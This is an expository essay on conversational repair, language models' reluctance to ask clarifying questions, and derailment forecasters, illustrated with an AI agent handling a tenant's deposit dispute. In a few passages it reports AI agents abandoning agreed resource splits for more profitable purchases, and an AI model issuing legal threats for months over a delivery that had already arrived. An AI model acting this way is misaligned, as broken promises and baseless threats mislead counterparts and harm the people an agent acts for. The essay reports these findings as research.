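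Silence is also harder to interpret. Conversation analysts time pauses in tenths of a second, and even a short gap after a remark can mean that the listener has a problem with it. A week without an email could mean that the other person refuses, agrees, is on holiday or never saw the message because a spam filter caught it. The automatic acknowledgement that the agent received doesn't settle which, because a machine sends the same one whatever the message says. A lack of objection doesn't prove understanding either. Schegloff points out that even in conversation, speakers sometimes notice that they have been misunderstood and let it pass.

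*Stand-Alone Facial Gestures as Other-Initiations of Repair* (Stolle and Pfeiffer, 2024) describes how people in videos of German conversations signalled trouble without speaking, by furrowing or raising their eyebrows, widening their eyes or freezing. An agent writing by email misses these signals too.

Meredith and Stokoe distinguish visible repair from the changes writers make while composing, which only the writers can see. When speakers stop and rephrase, listeners can hear that they are taking care. But if a clerk deletes an angry paragraph and sends two curt sentences, the reader doesn't know that the clerk held back. For the agent, though, composing is the easiest time to fix problems, because it can check its draft for words with two meanings before the clerk sees it.

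One clear advantage of writing is that the words remain. Schegloff notes that speakers can return to something said days or weeks earlier by quoting it. Third position depends on the reply that revealed the misunderstanding, not on how much time has passed, so on day 40 an agent can still correct the office's reading of an email from day 32 and point to the exact sentence.

People may also make less effort to fix a misunderstanding if they think they are writing to a machine. Thaler recorded 43 conversations in Italian and German between volunteers and Cleverbot or a closely related chatbot, and found 293 places where an unsuitable answer had caused trouble. Across both languages, the volunteers ignored the problem in about 35% of cases. In another 27%, they asked for a repair, didn't get a suitable one and gave up. They asked for a repair and got a suitable one in only 12%. Thaler treats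 the percentages as rough, and these chatbots are much older than today's language models, so an agent built on a current model would answer requests for repair far better. But a clerk who assumes that the tenant's emails come from an automated reminder system might not bother to ask about an odd reply, which would leave the agent's misreading uncorrected.

### The deposit exchange with each form of repair

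The clerk wrote, "As I said, this is being handled. Please stop sending these." The agent would reply differently with each form of repair.

| Form | What the agent could write | What the clerk has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Sorry, I don't follow." | Guess which sentence was unclear and explain it |
| Question about one part | "Which step is still outstanding?" | Name the step |
| Candidate understanding | "Do you mean that only the landlord's approval is missing?" | Answer yes or no |
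| Third-position repair | "I didn't mean to press you for payment today. I meant to ask which day to expect it." | Answer the original question again |

The open request is the worst choice here because the clerk's sentences were legible, and a clerk who has just asked for fewer emails will probably say the same thing again, more sharply.

The candidate understanding is the easiest to answer, but if the office is stalling, a dishonest clerk can just as easily say "yes." The agent can reduce this problem by also asking for a fact: "Do you mean that only the landlord's approval is missing? If so, when do you expect it?" An honest clerk can answer in a few words, while a dishonest one has to invent a date that the tenant can check.

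The interpretation the agent offers also matters. "Do you mean that you're refusing to return the deposit?" has the same grammar, but the clerk would have to begin by denying an accusation. When several interpretations are possible, it is better for the agent to offer a harmless one that the clerk can easily reject.

Third-position repair fits only if the clerk has misread the earlier emails. The clerk's reply, "Please stop sending these", suggests that the clerk took them as pressure to pay at once. If the agent was only asking for a date, it can say so. If its last email demanded the money by five o'clock, the clerk understood it correctly, and "I didn't mean to press you" would be untrue.

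Any of these questions can come across as a challenge. Schegloff and colleagues note that people regularly use and hear requests for repair as a sign that disagreement is coming. A colleague who asks "You sent it Monday?" may want to know the day or may be about to say that it never arrived. *Other-initiated repair in English* (Kendrick, 2015) addresses how to tell genuine requests from other uses of the same words, which the clerk will have to do from the text alone.

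Habits that are harmless in speech can therefore seem hostile in writing. Nearly half of the requests that Dingemanse and colleagues collected repeated some or all of the other person's words. If the agent does this in writing, as in "What do you mean by 'being handled'?", the quotation marks may look like mockery. "When did you say that?" is a fair question about the clerk's first three words, but it reads like cross-examination. The agent can lower the risk by explaining why it is asking and acknowledging that it may have missed something: "The tenant has asked me which day to expect the money, and I may have missed an earlier message. Do you have a date?"

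Suppose the clerk replies that a colleague phoned the tenant last Tuesday and said the money would arrive this Friday. The agent learns from this answer that it lacked part of the story, which puts it in fourth position. It can write, "I see, you had already told the tenant by phone. Thank you, we'll look out for it on Friday."

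## Whether language models ask when they are unsure

In the last example, the agent learned about the office's phone call only because it asked for a date. Any current language model can write such a question, but it is less certain that it will do so unprompted. Researchers have measured this since 2023, mostly by giving models vague requests from the models' own users.

### Early comparisons with people

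In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three "grounding acts". A clarification request checks what the other person meant, as when a pupil describes being class leader and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding. A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood.

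The researchers took real conversations from emotional support, language lessons and appeals for charity. They cut each one off just before the supporter, teacher or fundraiser spoke, had GPT-3.5 write the next message, and compared it with what the person had written. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of messages, compared with 11% for the model. Supporters asked for clarification in 3% of messages, and the model never did.

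When instructed to ask more questions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of messages, which was more often than people did. Its questions still matched poorly with the places where people had asked theirs. Telling an agent to "ask if you are unsure" may therefore add questions without putting them where they are needed.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real users talking to OpenAI's models and to Bing Chat in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. Their best-known finding is that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, based on comparing the models (2% of turns) with their own users (6%). In a third dataset, where a person played the assistant, that person also asked in only 2% of turns. The finding therefore doesn't show that a model asks less often than a person would in the same job.

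Other figures from the logs show a clearer difference between the models and the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% with a person. So the models tended to answer broadly, and users had to correct the mistakes. That is tolerable in a chat, where the user reads every answer, but an agent may send the clerk a message based on a wrong guess before the user can correct it.

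The same researchers built a test from 1,740 real opening requests, some of which called for a question from the model. The models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, handled 96% of the clear requests properly but asked a suitable question in only about 2% of the others.

People are also an imperfect standard. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and models on a shared task and reports that models sometimes asked for clarification, but people seldom asked about an ambiguous phrase directly. People acted on a guess instead, and the confusion sometimes came back later.

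### Newer models

A model may fail to ask because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, or it may notice and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these two cases with 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film. When the researchers asked ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When the researchers asked the question itself, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous.

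Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often, although no passage could show which film the user meant. A long email thread about the deposit could likewise make an agent less likely to ask, even though the thread never mentions the phone call.

Models from 2026 ask more, though still not often. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that search the web and write reports, using research questions with details removed. On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked the user something in 13–18% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and the other two agents did so in 2% or less. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. Their reports met the user's original need much less well, but the citations were as accurate as before, so a user who checked the sources would not have noticed the problem.

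*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including the newest, on 74 web tasks, such as gathering information, booking a stay or sending an email. A simulated user reworded each task in character, sometimes leaving things out, and answered any questions. On the information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. The other seven models stayed below 5%. On tasks that changed something on a website, the models asked in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review the work first, but in only 16% when the user just told them to act.

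Only 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with the task's requirements. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask before acting, its average completion score on the reworded tasks barely changed, going from 43.4% to 42.1%. But the simulated users were poor sources of information, and a tenant who knows whether the office phoned would give more useful answers. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it.

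A model can ask good questions and still answer incorrectly. In *FinInteract* (2026), a test with ambiguous financial questions, letting models ask clarifying questions improved accuracy for only two of 12. GPT-4o asked about the right kind of ambiguity 94% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5, but often failed to use the replies to reach a correct answer.

Success rates can hide an agent's failure to ask when it is unsure. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed runs in which an agent had picked the right item on a website after an ambiguous request. In 20 of the 23 successes by one model, Terra, at least two items still fitted the request when it chose. It had received a clarifying answer in only one. A correct guess on a shopping site counts as a success, but the same habit of guessing in a dispute may lead an agent to make an accusation.

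### Agents that agree on a plan and then break it

These tests involve an agent and its own user. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied two agents that had to reach an understanding with each other.

The two agents share a pool of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each has private projects that turn certain combinations of resources into points. For example, 3 wood and 2 stone might earn 50 points. The agents send up to five messages each, then each submits its purchases without seeing the other's. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool contains, which the researchers call an overdraw, neither scores that round. A game lasts four rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash were matched in every pairing and played 720 games in total, or 2,880 rounds.

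Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that each model had solved alone when it could see both sides' projects, so any failure came from working together rather than from an inability to plan. Exchanging messages helped a great deal, but pairs running on the same model still failed often. When the two sides' goals were fully compatible, these pairs found the best joint result in 70% of rounds with messages and 40% without. When goals conflicted most, they found it in 33% of rounds with messages and 7.5% without.

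Some pairs split a resource equally because that seemed fair, even though an unequal split would have given them more points in total. Some accepted an early proposal before learning what the other side needed, or repeated a mediocre split round after round. When one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds, most models did worse.

The failure most likely to cause a quarrel is a broken agreement. Overdraws occurred in 15.7% of rounds, and in 41.7% of those the agents had abandoned an agreement: they had settled on quantities in their messages and then at least one bought something else. In some transcripts, the agent that had proposed the split worked out a new one from scratch in its private reasoning, with no mention of its own proposal. In others, an agent's proposal had been accepted, and it then switched to a purchase that earned it more. A counterpart sees the same broken promise either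 way and has good reason to suspect bad faith. (A language model did the labelling, and its agreement with human labels on 40 rounds was only moderate, so these percentages are approximate.)

To find out how much of this came from missing information, the researchers ran another 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which both agents could see all the projects from the start.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects revealed |
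|---|---|---|
| Rounds with mistaken beliefs about the other side or the plan | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Rounds with an overdraw | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Repeating a poor split that the pair could have improved | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |

Clarifying questions help by supplying missing information. Revealing every project gives the agents more information than any question about the projects could, so the right-hand column suggests the most that such questions could achieve. With every project revealed, mistaken beliefs almost disappeared, but broken agreements hardly changed and the agents became more likely to stick with a poor plan.

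In the deposit case, the agent can ask and learn that the landlord still has to sign a form. But asking won't stop it from agreeing to wait until Friday and then sending a demand on Wednesday. To prevent that, the agent needs to record what it has promised and check each draft against that record.

The table covers one pair of fairly small models, and Yao and colleagues did not test the flagship models of the time. Their game was also calmer than a dispute, with threatening language in only 2.4% of rounds.

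### Why models answer instead of asking

One explanation is that developers train models on comparisons of single replies. A rater, human or machine, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. A question looks unhelpful beside a complete answer, and the rater chooses without seeing whether the user's reply to the question would have led to a better response.

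Shaikh and colleagues (2023) tested this by training an open model, Mistral 7B, and checking it at ten points in each training stage. Training on example conversations had no clear effect on how well the model's grounding acts matched people's. The later stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, made the match steadily worse. For clarification requests, the correlation between the amount of this training and agreement with people was −0.78. In that stage's data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

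The preferences in that dataset were synthetic, so they aren't direct evidence for the common interpretation that human raters dislike questions. The researchers also examined models that other developers had trained on human feedback, and those models also produced fewer grounding acts after preference training. This is better evidence about people and fits that interpretation, but it doesn't show that the raters were reacting to the questions themselves.

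A second explanation is that models often fail to recover from a wrong guess. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%. Models that took a wrong turn early usually failed to recover, even though later messages contained the information they needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a similar course when it made legal threats for months over a delivery that had already arrived.

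*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It argues that the simulated users were unusually passive and never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, so models that were capable of the task misunderstood what the users wanted. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance. Under both explanations, a wrong guess persists if nobody corrects it, and a clerk who has asked for no more emails is unlikely to correct one.

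### Training models to ask

If training discourages questions, different training might encourage them. But simply rewarding questions would produce an agent that asks about everything. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone had a similar result. Models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

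Their method, CIGAsk, uses one reward for asking well and another for asking at the right time. The model practises on queries for which the trainers know both the right answer and whether the query is ambiguous. When it asks a question and gets a reply, a separate model, which does not change during training, estimates how likely the right answer is with and without that reply. The question earns the difference between the logarithms:

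reward = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reply to a question raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 60%. The reward for the question is log 6, or about 1.8. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is zero, however polite or sensible the question sounded. At the end of the conversation, the model receives a further reward or penalty that depends on whether the query was ambiguous, which teaches it when to ask and when to answer. Training then makes conversations with higher total rewards more likely.

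Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores a whole set of questions together. Its tasks, in programming and database work, contain gaps and contradictions that an agent discovers only as it goes along. The reward builds on a score called Ask-F1. F1 scores combine precision, here the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the questions address:

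F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent faces four gaps. If it asks two useful questions, each covering one gap, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its reward, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. If it asks 20 questions, including four useful ones that cover every gap, its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1, so its reward falls to 0.33. The reward therefore discourages asking about everything. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on this reward asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks.

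Another trained agent, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases. The second figure is more informative, because an agent could score 100% on the first by always asking.

Asking more questions brings diminishing returns. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested an agent that writes database queries by telling it to ask a set number of questions. With a target of two, most of the questions concerned real ambiguities. With a target of ten, an average of 4.8 questions concerned real ambiguities, 2.9 were unimportant, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer.

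Clarification also seems to help less with constraints than with goals. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that it would raise task completion by 15.4 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but compliance by only 4.5 points when a constraint was unclear. An agent's mandate consists largely of constraints, such as not threatening court without permission, so a user shouldn't count on the agent to ask about any that the briefing left out.

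None of these methods has an obvious counterpart for disputes yet, because they depend on knowing what information was missing. Trainers could invent disputes with a fact hidden from the agent, such as last week's phone call. They could then let the agent question the tenant or the clerk, and reward it for finding the fact without annoying either of them.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

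The best field data come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Claude Code stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of stops and to seek approval before an action in 11%.

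Anthropic reads this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but also says the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data include the number of questions but not whether the questions prevented mistakes, and the data come from a setting where programmers can undo most errors. In a separate sample of actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The company's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and an agent that handles disputes sends messages like that routinely.

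A question can also make users less careful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people read answers that contained deliberate errors. When the model had first asked clarifying questions, they agreed with the faulty passage more often (66% of cases, compared with 57% without questions) and reported the error less often (30%, compared with 38%). A tenant who has just answered two sensible questions may approve the draft email without reading it closely.

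### Do stronger models need fewer questions?

A model that is better at inferring what its user wants should need to ask less often, but it can still guess wrong. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, removing the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema did no harm, because the agent covered severe cases anyway. When they removed the mention of tonsil surgery from a question about a drug for bleeding, the agent wrote mostly about coughing up blood, and its score halved. Both times the agent had assumed a common situation, which happened to be right only for the eczema question.

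In Li and colleagues' web tasks, all nine models lost between 28% and 45% of their performance when users were vague. The share lost had almost no relation to how well a model did on the original instructions (a correlation of −0.14), which suggests that stronger models can't reliably fill such gaps.

This is only modest evidence against the objection, because most of the losses had other causes. Missing requirements alone explained 17% of the cases in which a model did worse, while in 60% the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. Better models may well fix those errors without asking the user anything.

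A model also has to ask, rather than infer, when only someone else knows the missing fact. A stronger model might guess from "As I said" that the office had phoned, but the tenant would still have to confirm it.

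## Which warning signs can be detected before a thread turns hostile

An agent that doesn't notice it should ask a question might still respond to a warning from a separate program that monitors the correspondence. Since 2018, researchers have built programs that forecast derailment, which is when a civil exchange turns into personal attacks or open conflict. Most were built to help online forum moderators, so the evidence comes mainly from arguments among Wikipedia editors and among Reddit users, with very little from emails about money.

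### How a forecaster works

*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task of predicting which polite conversations will turn hostile, using 1,270 conversations between Wikipedia editors, arranged in pairs. Both conversations in a pair came from the same discussion page and began politely, but only one ended in a personal attack. A program read the first comment and first reply of each and had to pick the one that would end in an attack. Because both came from the same page, the program could not succeed just by learning which topics, such as politics, lead to fights.

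The program looked for politeness devices, such as greetings, thanks and hedges like "it seems", and for blunt ones, such as direct questions and sentences beginning with "you". It also sorted comments into six types, including offers to coordinate work and disputes about facts. It picked the thread that later turned hostile in 61.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and in 64.9% when the researchers added scores from an existing toxicity detector. When three human volunteers judged each of 100 pairs, their majority vote was correct 72% of the time.

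Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, replaced this single guess with a running forecast. After each new comment, their program reads the thread so far and estimates the probability that it will derail. It raises an alarm if

P(derailment | messages 1 to k) > T

where k is the number of messages so far and T is a threshold that the researchers set on a separate batch of threads. In the deposit case, the estimate might be 0.20 after the agent's first email, 0.35 after its third and 0.70 after the clerk's reply. With a threshold of 0.65, the program would raise the alarm just before the agent answers the clerk.

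The program has to decide after every message because nobody knows how many are left. On the Wikipedia conversations, it caught 77.1% of those that derailed, but it also raised an alarm in 44.1% of those that stayed civil, for an overall accuracy of 66.5%. Correct alarms came three comments before the attack on average, and over half came at least three hours before it. An agent can reread a thread in seconds, so that is plenty of time.

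Newer forecasters are modestly better. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, by Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), compared 13 models on 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. They counted a conversation as derailed if a moderator removed a comment for rudeness. To get a forecast from a language model, they asked it whether the conversation would turn into a personal attack and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The most accurate model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, was correct on 71.0% of conversations. It caught 76.1% of those that derailed and raised false alarms in 34.2% of the others.

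When Tran and colleagues gave Gemma only the latest comment each time, its accuracy fell only to 68.7%. Most of its skill therefore came from the tone of the last message, which a human reader would also notice. But without the rest of the thread, it could no longer revise its forecasts sensibly. It withdrew alarms incorrectly more often than correctly, whereas with the whole thread it had been right somewhat more often than wrong.

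A developer could ask a general-purpose model whether a thread will turn hostile instead of training one for the task, but the model may raise too many false alarms. *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested GPT-4o this way on Wikipedia conversations, half of which derailed. Even with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o predicted that 73.6% of the conversations would derail. A current model may well do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and most of the other forecasters in these studies are far smaller than the models behind current agents. But people given the same text also do only moderately well, which suggests that much of what decides the outcome isn't in the thread yet.

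### Threads that recover

A tense thread can calm down. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) compared how people and models account for this. Nine students read Reddit conversations one comment at a time and decided after each comment whether to raise an alarm or read on. In their second round, the students raised false alarms in 15.6% of the threads that stayed civil, while Gemma 2 9B raised them in 36.2%. But the students caught only 55.6% of the threads that derailed, fewer than the model did, so overall accuracy was about equal.

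The students raised alarms at slightly lower tension than the model did, by the model's own estimates, so they weren't simply waiting for worse language. Yet tension fell immediately after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's.

Kim and colleagues built a similar kind of waiting into the forecaster. When its estimate passes the threshold, another model writes ten plausible next replies, and the forecaster rates the thread again with each one added. If more than seven of the ten bring the estimate back below the threshold, the program waits for the next real message. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil threads while accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but the share of derailing threads it caught also fell, from 76.1% to 68.4%. Waiting equally often but at random did not work as well.

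In one thread about an actor's relationships with much younger women, a participant asked, "So what is your opinion?" and added a pointed guess. The forecaster's estimate rose above the threshold, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the program waited. The participant later explained that they had found the other person's view unclear and that the question was fair. Kim and colleagues read through the false alarms that waiting had avoided. In many of them, as in this thread, a remark looked hostile but someone had misread it, or the thread recovered.

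This method needs a change before an agent can use it. On a forum, someone else writes the next reply, but after the clerk's email, the agent writes it. So simulating calm replies would show only that the agent could write one, while the thread's recovery depends partly on whether the agent actually sends one.

### From forums to disputes

A forecaster trained on one kind of thread often does worse on another. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, trained forecasters on one site and tested them on another, using Wikipedia, Reddit and the software site GitHub. Their score gives equal weight to derailing and civil threads and is averaged over several sizes of training set. A standard model scored 71 on GitHub after training there, but 59 after training on either of the other sites. It scored 35 when trained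 on GitHub and tested on Reddit, below the 50 expected from guessing, partly because the threshold for predicting derailment that suited GitHub was wrong for Reddit.

Yuan and colleagues reduced the loss by also training forecasters to recognise what each sentence does, such as complain, ask or promise. These actions vary less between sites than vocabulary does. One such forecaster scored 65 on GitHub after training on Wikipedia. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) also tries to rely less on particular words. It uses a language model to summarise how a GitHub conversation is developing, then bases the forecast on the summary. A letting office's emails differ from the conversations on all three sites, so a developer would have to test any of these forecasters on real disputes before relying on it.

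The closest large collection of disputes is *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025). Its 4,061 participants, from more than 75 countries, played the buyer or seller of a basketball jersey and argued by text chat. The buyer believed the seller had sent the wrong shirt, the seller believed the listing was accurate, and each had heard that the other had posted a damaging review. They could agree on the refund, the reviews and any apologies, or walk away.

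Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analysed 2,025 of these disputes and found that 19% ended without a settlement. The rate was 33% in the quarter of disputes with the most frustration and 6% in the quarter with the least. However, participants reported their frustration afterwards, and those whose talks had failed may have remembered more of it, so these results don't yet show that frustration can be used to predict failure.

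But a program could estimate that frustration from the messages. GPT-4o's ratings of anger correlated at 0.54 with the frustration that participants reported, compared with 0.29 for an older emotion detector, which had labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy. In some cases, the emotions that GPT-4o identified accounted for over 40% of the variation in how participants felt about the outcome, whereas the figure in earlier research on ordinary bargaining was about 5%. Emotion in the text therefore seems more informative in a dispute than in a sale. However, a dispute can end without a settlement and without any insult, so a program that predicts a failure to settle won't necessarily predict insults.

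### Signs of hostility and signs of misreading

Models that forecast whether a conversation will turn hostile are usually trained on datasets that record only whether a personal attack happened, so they learn signs of hostility. These datasets don't record the cause, which can be an accidental misunderstanding, cultural differences or malice, according to *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* (Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, 2021). An agent also needs to know whether someone has misread something, because more information can correct a misreading but may not help with malice.

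| Sign | What it may indicate | Evidence as an early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that open with "you" or blame the reader | Hostility | Tested on forums |
| Bare questions, such as "Why isn't this done?" | Hostility | Tested on forums |
| No greeting, thanks or hedging | Hostility | Tested on forums |
| Rising anger | Hostility | Linked to failed settlements in KODIS |
| A new deadline | Hostility | Proposal |
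| A superior copied in | Hostility | Proposal |
| An answer that misses the question | Misreading | Proposal, based on studies of repair |
| The same explanation given twice | Misreading | Proposal |
| "As I said" | Misreading, or irritation | Proposal |
| A corrected fact | Misreading | Proposal, based on studies of repair |
| Several readings of one message that disagree | Misreading | Proposal, with related methods tested |

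In the Wikipedia conversations, direct questions and sentences opening with "you" were significantly more common in first comments that were later followed by an attack, while greetings, thanks and hedges were more common in those that weren't. In conversations that stayed civil, the first reply more often had sentences starting with "I" or "we". These are correlations, so adding a greeting will not necessarily prevent an attack.

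Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at the person who would later attack and the one who wouldn't. When the future attacker wrote first, the other person used "you" unusually often in their reply, perhaps because they were pushing back. An agent could contribute to the warning signs in the same way without attacking anyone.

The forum studies did not test deadlines or copied-in superiors as separate signs. A program can easily find a deadline in the text or a superior in the address line, but either can have an innocent explanation. The clerk may copy in a manager because only the manager can release the money. The tenant's agent has been asking for a date, so it should not treat a date from the office as an attack.

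Most signs of misreading come from the study of repair. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) lists a non-answer, a response that doesn't fit and a request for clarification as common triggers for repair. If the agent asks for a payment date and the clerk replies with a list of deductions, one of them has probably misunderstood the other. But recognising a non-answer takes judgement. For *Did they answer?* (2021), researchers collected several people's readings of replies in US congressional hearings, because readers could reasonably disagree about whether a witness had answered or was sincere.

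Requests for repair are also hard to detect. *"Mm, Wat?"* (2025) describes a program that finds them in recorded conversations. The program worked better when it could use tone of voice and the talk before and after the request, but it still struggled with short requests that had few distinctive features. A program monitoring an email thread live would have no tone of voice to use and couldn't see the message after the request.

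Some signs of misreading could be good news, because someone who is explaining what they meant is still trying to be understood. Kim and colleagues compared replies that followed the alarms their program kept with replies that followed the alarms it held back. Typical phrases after the kept alarms included "people like you" and "the fact that you". Phrases such as "use the word" and "would argue that", which discuss what a term means or soften a disagreement, were more common after the held-back alarms. A detector should therefore report signs of misreading separately. If it added them to a hostility score, it could raise the alarm just as the two sides were sorting things out.

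To test these signs, researchers would need disputes with the misunderstandings already marked. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025) describes a procedure they could use. Annotators mark each misunderstanding as acknowledged or unrecognised, depending on whether the speakers seemed to notice it, and then check any that Google's Gemini finds. The unrecognised ones matter most here because neither side will ask about them.

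### When several readings disagree

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can interpret the same email differently on different attempts. An agent could therefore generate, say, ten independent readings of the clerk's reply before settling on one. Suppose five conclude that the office is stalling, three that it has approved the payment and two that it is waiting for the landlord. Of the 45 possible pairs of readings, 31 (69%) disagree. If nine readings had agreed and one had differed, only 9 pairs (20%) would disagree. A high percentage would be a sign that the message is ambiguous, even if the agent's first reading had sounded certain.

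The derailment studies have tested related ideas. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan sampled five possible continuations of each conversation, classified each one and took a majority vote. This raised one model's accuracy on Wikipedia threads from 64.5% to 71.4%, but the model made each forecast just before the final comment, and a live program could not identify that moment. Kim and colleagues describe a version of their forecaster that waits when five separately trained copies disagree about the risk. Both methods use several predictions of what will happen next, whereas the agent needs to compare interpretations of what someone has already written.

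Agreement among the ten readings is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all ten come from one model with one briefing. If the tenant's account leaves out the phone call, all ten will miss it, and an angry briefing could produce ten confident accusations. It would help to base some of the readings on only the emails and the lease, without the user's opinion of the office. If those readings are milder, the suspicion came from the briefing.

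### Why most alarms would be false

All the test sets above except GitHub's contain equal numbers of derailing and civil threads, unlike real correspondence. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, and Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil list the balanced data as a limitation of their results. Nobody seems to know the rate for disputes that agents handle, so the 5% used here is an assumption.

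Take 1,000 threads, of which 50 will derail. A detector that catches 70% of these raises 35 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the other 950 threads, it raises 190 false ones:

35 / (35 + 190) = 15.6%

About 16% of the detector's alarms are right in real use, where 19 threads stay civil for every one that derails. On a balanced test set, 70 of every 90 alarms would be right, or 78%. The detector would be just as good at telling threads apart in real use, but there would be more false alarms for each correct one because a much larger share of the threads are civil.

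The same calculation works for the forecasters in these studies and for the students, if they would catch the same share of derailing threads and wrongly flag the same share of civil ones in real correspondence as they did when tested.

| Forecaster | Alarms that are right if 50% of threads derail | If 20% derail | If 5% derail | If 1% derail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector in the example | 78% | 47% | 16% | 3% |
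| Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's program | 64% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, waiting when recovery looks likely | 72% | 39% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, second round | 78% | 47% | 16% | 3% |

An alarm from the example detector multiplies the odds of derailment by 70/20, or 3.5. That is only slightly more than in the earlier example, where a single curt reply tripled the odds of bad faith.

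Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of a detector when few threads turn hostile. If 5% of threads do, the example detector classifies 79.5% of all threads correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would classify 95% correctly.

Balanced sets also make a detector look better than it is because researchers usually choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on them. When derailment is rare, the threshold should be higher, and the detector will then catch fewer derailing threads. If 5% of threads derail and the example detector still catches 70% of them, at least half of its alarms will be right only if it flags no more than 3.7% of civil threads. None of the forecasters here comes close to that performance.

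Long threads also make false alarms more likely. Yuan and colleagues point out that under the usual rule, one high estimate flags the whole conversation, even if every later estimate is low. If each message in a civil thread had an independent 4% chance of causing a false alarm, 22% of six-message threads would have at least one, as would 39% of twelve-message threads. They average the estimates instead, which smooths out isolated spikes. But an average reacts slowly, and in a six-email dispute the spike it smooths out may come from the clerk's only reply.

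The balanced sets are in one respect harder than real life, because pairing threads by topic removes clues that a working detector could use, such as the sum in dispute or the number of unanswered reminders. A detector built for one company's disputes might therefore do better than the figures in the table, but it would still have to find the few threads that derail among the many that don't.

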